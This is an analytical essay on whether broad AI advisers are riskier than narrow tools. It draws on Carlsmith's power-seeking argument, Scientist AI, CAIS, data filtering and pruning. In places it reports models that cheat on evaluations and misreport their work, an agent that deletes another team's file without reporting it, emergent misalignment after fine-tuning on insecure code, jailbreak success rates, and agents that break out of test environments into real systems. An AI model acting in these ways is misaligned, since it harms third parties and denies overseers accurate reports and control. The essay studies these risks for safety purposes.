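A model of the user is only one feature of what people call a general system. Such a system may also know many facts, understand its own situation, plan far ahead, keep the same goals over time, and act on the world. The objection to narrow tools assumes that these features come together. Its third premise is that a system with broad models of the world and of people has the hazards that narrow tools are meant to avoid. If designers can leave out the dangerous features and keep the ones that good advice needs, the premise is false as it stands.

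### Six parts of generality

| Part | Advice that needs it | Harm it makes possible | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad factual knowledge | Open-ended questions, such as whether a patient can go home | Expert help for someone who wants to do harm | Yes, if a user has bad intentions |
| Models of people | Advice that depends on someone's values, or on whether they will follow it | Manipulation | No, something must also favour answers for their effect |
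| Situational awareness | Advice that depends on what the system cannot see or do | Good behaviour in tests and bad behaviour in use | No, the system also needs an aim its developers would reject |
| Long-horizon planning | Treating a long illness, preparing a policy | Plans with harmful steps that nobody notices | Only if the user cannot check the plan |
| Stable goals | Almost none | Resistance to correction | No, the system also needs planning and some influence on events |
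| Power to act | None | Mistakes that take effect before anyone can stop them | Yes, even in a narrow system |

The power to act is the part of generality that most clearly carries danger. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software had no model of people or of anything outside the market, but it could place orders. If it had only recommended trades, a trader would probably have noticed that the first few were absurd.

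Situational awareness is harder to judge, because an adviser needs some of it. A medical adviser should take into account that it has read the notes but cannot examine the patient, and that its training ended before the latest guideline came out. Information about how its developers test it is more dangerous and much less useful. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, since a model can use facts about itself to guess a good deal about who might be testing it. But information about testing does no harm unless the model has some reason to behave differently when nobody is checking.

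An adviser usually doesn't need goals of its own. A system that helps a patient manage diabetes for years should remember that the patient hates injections, but it can store this as a fact about the patient, in a file the patient can change. A stable goal is dangerous when the system would keep pursuing it after its users or developers wanted it to stop.

### Carlsmith and Aguirre on dangerous combinations

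Two well-known schemes also locate the danger in combinations. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the fear that AI systems will take power from people permanently. He focused on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
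- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves skillfully but lacks this awareness because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. A system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't work against people who try to correct it.

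*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds situational awareness as a precondition. This differs from strategic awareness, because a system could understand in general how organisations gain power without knowing that it is an AI or whether its developers are still training it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) does not want developers to combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would make developers of systems that combine all three strictly liable for harm, and give makers of more limited systems some protection from that liability.

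Aguirre's and Carlsmith's schemes look alike but treat breadth differently. Aguirre counts breadth as one of three dimensions, so narrowing a system's scope moves it away from the danger. Carlsmith does not require a system to be good at many things. Breadth enters his scheme only through strategic awareness, which requires the system's model of the world to cover power. Applying both sets of definitions to some imagined systems shows the difference.

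| Imagined system | All three of Carlsmith's properties? | All three of Aguirre's? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts protein shapes | No | No |
| Superhuman hacker, poor at everything else, that plans how to avoid being switched off | Yes | No, it lacks generality |
| Brilliant answerer of any question, with no objective of its own | No, it does not plan for an objective | No, it lacks autonomy |
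| Brilliant answerer that chooses its answers to promote an objective | Yes, if it understands power | No, it lacks autonomy |

For decision support, the most important case is a system that only answers questions but has an objective of its own. Carlsmith states that a system like this may still count as an agent, because it can carry out a plan through its answers. A model that drafts an excellent business plan on request does not count unless it chose that plan to promote its own objective. On his account, limiting a system to advice is not enough to prevent the danger he fears, and broad knowledge without an objective does not create it.

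Carlsmith seems closer to the truth about takeover, since a specialist hacking system with its own aims would be more alarming than a system with broad knowledge and no aims. But Aguirre's scheme covers more kinds of harm. He warns that AI could spread the ability to make weapons, and that many of the risks would remain even if developers could make systems reliably do what people want. For such risks, breadth matters even when the system has no objective.

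### Hazards of a system that only answers

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) concludes that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The simplest danger is a malicious user. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes tests of how often an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards obtains help with weapons. For biological weapons, the rate per attempt was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give a user an even chance of succeeding at least once at the 2.9% rate. Real attempts are not independent, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards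 weaken under sustained pressure.

Breadth poses a special problem because poisoners, like doctors, don't know in advance which fact will matter, so they may need a broad adviser. This problem remains even though a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and even though narrow tools can be misused too. For example, a program that finds security flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

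Well-meaning users can also cause harm by failing to ask the right question. In one thought experiment, someone asks a language model to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works, and the user publishes it. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so the model's answer didn't include that risk. If users overlook a crucial question once in every 1,000 requests, a million requests will produce about 1,000 oversights.

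Sceptics answer that people have learned to use dangerous technologies with fewer accidents over time, and that they can check a design with other tools. This is reasonable where mistakes are small and reversible, but nobody can take back a published design. The example also complicates the case against breadth, because an adviser that better understood what people care about would have raised the danger unprompted. Removing its model of people could therefore make this kind of accident more likely.

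Predictions can also help to bring themselves about. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability p that a bank will fail. Let f(p) be the real probability once depositors have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if:

*p = f(p)*

Suppose a system publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.3, few people withdraw their money and the real probability is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or more, there is a run on the bank and the real probability is 0.99. The system can therefore publish either 0.05 or 0.99 and be calibrated. The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. Lower scores are better, so a system that chose its forecast purely for accuracy would publish 0.99 and help cause the bank to fail.

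Whether a real system would make a forecast that causes a bank run depends on how it was trained. A model fitted to past bank failures could not influence them, so its training never rewarded it for causing a run. The risk is greater if developers keep training it on what happens after it publishes its forecasts. Even without such a reward, a system that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer a harmless forecast over one that causes a run.

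This hazard does not depend on broad knowledge, since a simple risk score could start the same run if enough people trusted it. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), showed that narrow medical models can do similar damage. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, those patients may die sooner, and their deaths make the model look accurate. A broad model could at least predict how readers will react, and it could use that knowledge to warn them or to exploit them.

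Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a problem specific to broad predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They considered a language model that predicts what text would appear in a given situation. A user who wants first-rate research might prompt it with the opening of a celebrated paper from 2040. To continue the paper accurately, the model has to estimate who would have written it, and by 2040 the likely author may be another AI. If that AI would plausibly have harmful aims, a faithful imitation of its work could include a deliberate flaw, even though the predictor has no aims of its own.

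Hubinger and colleagues suggest wording the prompt to make a human author more likely. The worry applies less directly to today's chatbots, whose developers have trained them further to follow instructions instead of only continuing text. A narrow predictor, such as a sepsis score, would not have the problem because it cannot imitate an author.

That further training has its own hazard, which is that advice may be selected for its effect on the reader, as Yudkowsky feared. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke started from the same problem in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), and the persuasion experiments suggest that such selection works on a small scale. In Gray Swan's tests for related faults in ordinary assistants, where lower scores are better, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for manipulative design tricks.

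Karnofsky's claim that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone is true if developers score its answers against something the reader cannot change, such as last year's weather, but not if they reward answers that readers like. Here too, the danger comes more from the feedback than from the breadth of the model's knowledge. Programs that choose which video to show next can learn to exploit people's habits from a record of clicks, without understanding human life more broadly.

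### General models that behave very differently

Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, or cheating, suggest that general models do not all behave about equally badly, as we would expect if breadth alone determined how a system behaves. An agent cheats in these tests if it satisfies the scoring through a shortcut without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary it should respect. Faisal describes how Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and ran every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

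| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all these models learned from very broad data. Rates also differ greatly between models from the same company. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of the best few models may be due to chance, but chance cannot explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

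In the security tests described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than the others, and AISI concluded that training methods do much to shape the behaviour. When testers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. An AI adviser with no power to act could also cheat, for example by claiming to have checked a calculation when it hasn't.

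These comparisons include no narrow systems, so they can't show whether breadth makes cheating more likely. Narrow systems can cheat too. In 2016, OpenAI described a program trained on a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. That program could exploit only its own game, whereas the models AISI tested searched the internet for solutions and attacked systems outside the task. Broader systems seem to have more shortcuts available, but whether they take them depends largely on their training.

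### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a hazard that does depend on breadth. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned. Some recommended that AI should enslave people, for example, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

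Betley and colleagues repeated the training with the same kind of code, but this time the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The model's answers on other subjects stayed normal, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The original model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that secretly harms its users, and to have applied it to other subjects.

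In a follow-up closer to decision support, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

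If a sepsis score is fitted to bad data, the harm is limited to bad sepsis scores. But a fault in the medical training of an adviser built from a general model could make it untrustworthy on every subject, and testing it only on medicine might miss the problem. This supports the third premise, even for a system with a narrow task and no power to act.

The experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they do not imply that ordinary medical training has this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found an internal pattern, associated with morally dubious characters, that strongly influenced whether a model behaved this way. Repairs can spread as well, since training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

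### Models that entered real systems

In summer 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken into real computer systems, or tried to, during security tests. The cases differ in how the models got access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. In a separate AISI test, the testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there.

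Without an internet connection, the same conduct would have affected only a simulation, so these incidents support limits on a system's authority. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as serious. The models were running without their usual security safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use.

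Access was only one cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning would also be a fault in an adviser, which might explain away a symptom that didn't fit its first diagnosis. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Better situational awareness might have prevented some of the harm, so treating it as purely dangerous would be a mistake.

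OpenAI's case is less reassuring about limits on authority. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that their developers had meant to keep offline, and attacked an outside company while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. But the agents already had considerable power to act, because they could run programs inside the test environment. A system that can only send text to a doctor has far fewer ways to escape, although it can still try to influence the doctor.

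### How much of the third premise survives?

The premise that generality is dangerous holds almost entirely for misuse. A broad model can help a malicious user even if it has no goals, plans or access of its own, and limiting it to advice doesn't prevent this, because advice is what the user wants. Breadth also adds the risk of emergent misalignment, in which faults in one part of a general model's training can spread to the rest of its behavior.

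A model of people gives a system the means to manipulate them, but its training or its owner's instructions must also favour answers for their effect. Takeover requires even more. A system needs a broad model of the world to understand what power would bring, but in Carlsmith's scheme it must also plan in pursuit of its own objectives. The cheating rates and security incidents give no reason to think that a system acquires such objectives by knowing more facts.

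The best defence of the premise is that the missing parts are easy to add. Programmers can leave out the one instruction that would turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent, but other people can put it back. A short program can send a general model's recommendations to software that carries them out, return the results to the model and prompt it for the next recommendation. Adding the same program to a sepsis score would produce a machine that orders antibiotics, perhaps wrongly, but could never plan to avoid being switched off.

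Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect people to build systems that have both planning ability and strategic awareness. Such systems are useful, building them may be the most efficient way to automate valuable tasks, and these abilities may emerge as by-products of making a system more sophisticated. He notes that many tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to need either ability, and that specialised systems may need them less. The first two reasons concern what people choose to build, so laws and company rules could change the outcome. The third is more troubling for advisers, because developers could create a planner by accident.

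A more defensible version of the premise is that people can misuse a broad adviser as it stands, and can easily turn it into something more dangerous. How serious this is depends on who can use the model and who can modify it. A hospital that runs a broad adviser on its own computers for its own doctors has little reason to fear that one of them will ask for help with a weapon. A developer that offers the same model to the public has to expect that somebody will make that request. If the developer publishes the model for download, it can no longer keep the model from acting.

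## Designs that try to keep breadth and remove the danger

Researchers have proposed several designs to keep the broad knowledge an adviser needs and remove what makes it dangerous. These designs divide the knowledge among many services, train a model to have no goals, keep dangerous topics out of the training data, or extract a small model from a large one. If any of them gives good advice without the danger, the third premise is wrong about that kind of system.

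### Many narrow services joined together

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become general without any single general agent. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Developers would build many separate systems, each with a bounded task such as translating text or designing a circuit. Some services would build new ones, so the range could grow until it covered whatever a general system could do. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", "does the work of" the G in AGI, for "general".

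No component would have the task of improving itself or pursuing an aim in the world at large. Drexler expected developers to select components that do their task well and efficiently, so a component that used computing power for anything else would be less likely to be chosen. Developers could also test each component thoroughly before release.

The hard part is combining the services. Suppose a hurricane may hit a coastal city in 30 hours, and an official has three narrow tools (the numbers are invented):

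- The weather tool gives a 0.2 chance of a direct hit.
- The traffic tool estimates that everyone could drive out in 20 hours.
- The hospital tool estimates that moving all the patients would cause four deaths.

The official expects, based on past storms, that a direct hit would kill 100 people if everyone stays and 10 if the city has emptied. The hospital tool's prediction was based on each ambulance journey taking an hour. With the whole city on the road, each journey would take five hours, and the tool would predict 24 deaths for journeys that long.

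| Plan | Deaths from moving patients | Expected deaths from the storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 20 |
| Everyone leaves at once, with one-hour ambulance journeys | 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 6 |
| Everyone leaves at once, with five-hour ambulance journeys | 24 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 26 |
| Patients leave first, everyone else six hours later | 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 6 |

The last plan takes 26 hours, so there is time for it. None of the three tools could have produced it, although each gave a correct answer to its own question. Someone had to notice that the traffic tool's answer was relevant to the hospital tool's question.

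The designers could write a program that always passes journey times from one tool to the other. This keeps everything narrow, but it covers only the connections they thought of, and they may not have considered that rain could close the coast road early or that petrol stations could run dry. Three tools have six possible one-way connections, and 30 tools have 870, so the designers face much the same problem as McCarthy and Hayes did with their frame axioms.

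A general model could look for the connections instead, but the system as a whole would then be general again. Drexler accepts this. He writes that a broad, well-integrated set of services is itself general artificial intelligence, but that it doesn't have to be a single agent. He suggests coordinating services by representing tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, with related ones close together, so that a program can find the service nearest to each task. The program would find a tool for estimating ambulance times only after somebody had thought to ask about them.

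If the official combines the answers, the system stays narrow. An experienced official may think of the ambulances, or may phone the hospital and hear that half the drivers live in the flood zone. But this takes time, and the official will miss some connections that a broader system would find. Dawes's work suggests that people are better at spotting considerations than at adding them up, so a program should at least do the adding.

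Drexler thinks people can keep strategic decisions for themselves without losing much, because speed matters most in tactical tasks such as guiding a missile, and a system that could make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. A leader in a hurry could choose quickly from those options. But the system must combine the tools to produce them, so this arrangement limits its authority and leaves its knowledge broad.

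Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's worry about advice chosen for its effect on the user, by having developers reward an adviser for the result *given that the user follows the advice*. Moving the patients first would save 14 lives compared with staying. If the official has a 50% chance of accepting that advice, it saves seven lives on average. Exaggerating the danger might raise the chance to 90% and the average to 12.6, so rewarding the adviser for actual results rewards exaggeration. Under Drexler's scheme, the adviser earns 14 whether or not it exaggerates. This requires good estimates of what would have happened if the official had followed advice that was in fact rejected, and these are hard to get. Drexler adds that companies competing for users may still favour appealing advice over useful advice.

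CAIS is an argument about how AI could develop, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge, but general language models now do much of this. His argument about narrow tasks has held up better. He argued, using translation as an example, that a system with a narrow task may need unlimited knowledge of the world, and that this knowledge does not make the task any less bounded. Cassi's forecasting system fits this description because it applies general models to a narrow task.

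### Scientist AI, a broad model without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would keep broad knowledge in one system and explain the world without acting on it. Of the three parts into which they divide agency, the design keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and greatly reduces affordances, meaning the actions open to the system.

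Scientist AI has two parts. The world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, each with a probability. The inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. If D is the data and T stands for each theory in turn, the ideal answer is:

*P(Y | X, D) = the sum over all theories T of P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)*

Suppose the official asks whether the sea wall will fail in the storm. One theory, with probability 0.7, is that the wall is sound and has a 0.05 chance of failing. The other, with probability 0.3, is that its foundations have worn away and it has a 0.6 chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would report 0.05 and leave the official far too confident that the wall will hold.

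The inference machine keeps no memory between questions and has no lasting goals. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because each question has one correct probability given the world model, and more computing brings the system's answer closer to it. Their short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model to estimate the risks of what other AI systems propose to do. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, which is one of the things they want to avoid, so they expect stronger guarantees only from a system trained from scratch.

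In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, with $40 million from philanthropists to develop the idea, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* A year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a formal argument that the design's central component, the Predictor, would be safe. The argument depends mainly on two features of the Predictor's training.

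The first is contextualisation, which separates facts from claims about them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record that the company said this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe. The Predictor should therefore learn to explain what people say instead of repeating it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this also gives the Predictor no reason to copy deceptive or self-preserving behaviour from human writing.

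The second is consequence invariance. Developers never train the Predictor on what happens after it publishes an answer, so training doesn't reward answers that make themselves come true. This removes the feedback that could teach a forecaster to cause a bank run by predicting one.

Removing the feedback does not stop a forecast from accidentally causing a bank run. The 2025 proposal was to have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist. That is awkward for an official who wants to know how the public will respond to a warning. In the 2026 version, the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, and a guardrail uses these forecasts to decide whether to release each answer. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the answer. Suppose a bank has a 0.05 chance of failing if the system publishes nothing and a 0.99 chance if it publishes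 a forecast of failure. The log-odds are −2.9 and 4.6, a difference of 7.5. If the limit is 1, the system withholds the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, one likely to cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that these patterns are very rare among possible Predictors and that training does not directly favour them. Suppose a disaster requires 20 specific underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰, but if a single gap in the data would cause all of them, it is one in ten. The proof does not cover such a gap, because it measures safety against the best predictions that the available data allow.

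*AI and World Models* (2026) criticises the original proposal for using neural networks. Nobody has a workable theory of what a trained network contains, so nobody can prove general results about a world model or inference machine made from one. The later proof partly avoids this objection, because it concerns what training is likely to produce and does not require understanding a particular network. But it assumes a lot about how training behaves, which may be just as hard to check. The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical, partly because the 2026 paper states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

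As an adviser, the Predictor would supply probabilities, and a scaffold would have to supply the plans. For the evacuation, the scaffold could list several plans and query the Predictor for the probability of more than 50 deaths under each. Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that may bear on a question, such as "ambulances will share the road with everyone else", and the Predictor estimates whether they are true. If this worked well, it would help with finding the relevant fact, which was the hardest part of the frame problem.

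Scientist AI would keep nearly all the knowledge that worried Yudkowsky, including a detailed understanding of how people deceive one another. The safety argument does not cover misuse. Even if it is correct that a broad model need not have aims of its own, someone could still use the model to plan a poisoning.

### Leaving dangerous topics out of the training data

Developers can address misuse directly by filtering out text about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it. Most safeguards are added after training and only make a model less likely to use what it has learned, which is why further training could undo them so cheaply in Esvelt's test.

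Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents using a list of terms, then used a classifier to select which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

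O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted relearning the missing material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand.

Even so, the attack takes little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for this attack. A single modern AI chip could do that in a day. Collecting 300 million tokens of useful text about biological threats is probably harder, at least for someone without scientific training.

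The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine, because its general skill at reading and reasoning remains intact. Filtering therefore protects better against people who don't know what to look for than against people who already have the right papers.

Filtering also removes harmless text. Suppose 100,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, and a filter removes 95% of these and 2% of the rest. It leaves 5,000 dangerous documents and removes about two million harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would be about ordinary biology, so a test on unrelated subjects would not reveal the damage. A doctor whose patient has anthrax needs an adviser that can recognise it, but may not suspect anthrax or know that the adviser lacks the information. Like MYCIN with cholera, the adviser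 might give a confident answer that leaves out the most important fact.

The same weakness makes a partial remedy possible. Because the model can use what it reads, a hospital could connect it to a library on infectious diseases and limit access to its own doctors. This would keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model itself, which anybody might copy.

Removing dangerous material from training data works better for recipes and technical details than for skills. A developer can remove laboratory protocols, but a model can learn to manipulate people from novels, letters, advertisements and ordinary conversation. Removing all of these would also remove what an adviser needs to understand a frightened patient.

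### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Developers could also train a general model and then keep only the part they need. Eric Michaud and colleagues studied the difficulties of this approach in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), starting with why anyone would need the general model at all.

Experiments with an artificial task found that a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of tasks to learn a narrow one. The task was based on parity, which means judging whether the number of 1s in a set of digits is odd or even. Suppose the answer depends on six digits hidden among many others. A network that has found five of them can still do no better than guess, because the sixth may change the answer, so its results don't show that it is close. If its training also includes two easier puzzles, each using a different three of the six digits, the network can learn those first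 and combine the results.

Similarly, a medical model may need to learn language, arithmetic and everyday cause and effect before it can learn from a case history. This would help explain why the medical language models discussed earlier all began as general ones. But the experiments demonstrated the effect only in an artificial task, so we can't infer from them how much breadth a medical adviser needs.

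Two common ways to extract the skill afterwards are pruning, which removes the parts of the network that contribute least to the desired task, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the large model's answers on chosen examples. Michaud and colleagues found that pruning could work better than distillation, but that skills often aren't cleanly separated into different parts of the network.

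Suppose, for example, that a network has 100 parts. Medical advice uses 60 of them and designing poisons uses 50, with 30 used by both. The developers can safely remove the 20 parts that only the poison skill uses. Removing the 30 shared parts would damage the medical advice, but if they stay, some retraining might be enough to restore much of the unwanted skill.

Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap by training the network further with an added penalty:

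*total loss = error on the wanted task + λ × a penalty for the parts in use*

A larger λ (lambda) pushes the network to use fewer parts for the wanted task, which makes the other parts easier to remove. The aim is to gather the wanted skill in one place and rid the network of its other skills.

Even with a perfect pruning method, developers would still have to decide what knowledge the adviser needs. For a closed task, such as reading mammograms, they can collect examples that cover nearly everything. For advice on going home from hospital, they might use 100,000 past cases and remove any knowledge those cases didn't require. If none of the cases came from a week with a hurricane, the adviser might recommend sending a patient home to a street the city was about to evacuate. Pruning is therefore most promising for closed tasks, where a narrow tool would probably have been good enough anyway.

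### Will the tools stay tools?

All these designs may fail if people, or the systems themselves, turn the finished tool into an agent. Stuart Armstrong describes how this could happen in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might only arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

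A commenter replied that people can ask for something finite and tell the tool to stop. Google Maps, for example, gives directions without trying to take over the car. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest one plan and stop, but that plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. He is right about a system that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score. A system that only estimates probabilities for plans people have listed does not do that search, though people may list a plan that involves an agent.

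People have good reason to prefer agents to tools, because agents save them work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, since choosing actions is part of solving most problems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

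Defenders of tools answer that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of data, which requires no agent. Agents would then be one product among several. Spreadsheets, for example, do nothing until someone uses them, and they are still popular. This reply is stronger against the claim that tools must be less intelligent than against the claim that people will prefer agents for many jobs.

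How much an agent gains by skipping human approval depends on the job. Suppose a trading program decides in a thousandth of a second, and a person takes ten seconds to approve each trade. Removing the person makes trading about 10,000 times as fast. In the evacuation, the official might take 30 minutes to approve a plan that needs 20 hours on the road, so removing the official would save about 2% of the time. Competition therefore creates much less pressure to remove human approval from slow, high-stakes decisions, including many where people most want broad advice.

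Even without competition, a Scientist AI is easy to turn into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper. A scaffold around it would repeatedly choose the action *a* with the highest P(goal | *a*, everything observed so far). The combined system would have a goal even though the Predictor has none, and a more accurate Predictor would make the system better at achieving that goal.

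Drexler makes a similar concession. In a passage quoted in the post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he expects a world where dangerous agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He hopes that people will already have powerful advisory and security services by then and can use them for defence. The post points out that this danger is no reason to give up on safer designs, since anyone who can build a well-behaved AI can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one.

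Laws can keep companies from gaining a competitive advantage by removing human oversight. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules already require such oversight for much biomedical research and treatment. Where only a doctor may prescribe a drug, a company cannot legally sell software that prescribes by itself, so it has no way to use that software to beat slower rivals. An evacuation order likewise has to come from someone with the authority to give it. But a person can sign off without checking carefully, as the clinical officers' handling of red alerts in the Kenyan trial suggests.

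A company that runs the model on its own computers could release only probabilities for approved kinds of question, require users to identify themselves and limit how often they ask. A scaffold that turns a predictor into an agent has to query the model again after every action with a new observation, and the company could look for that pattern. A user could disguise the pattern by asking slowly from several accounts, but this would also slow down the agent.

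None of these limits apply once someone has downloaded the model. Filtering and pruning still offer some protection, because a scaffold can let a model act but cannot by itself supply knowledge the model lacks. However, a scaffold connected to a search engine could supply much of that knowledge.
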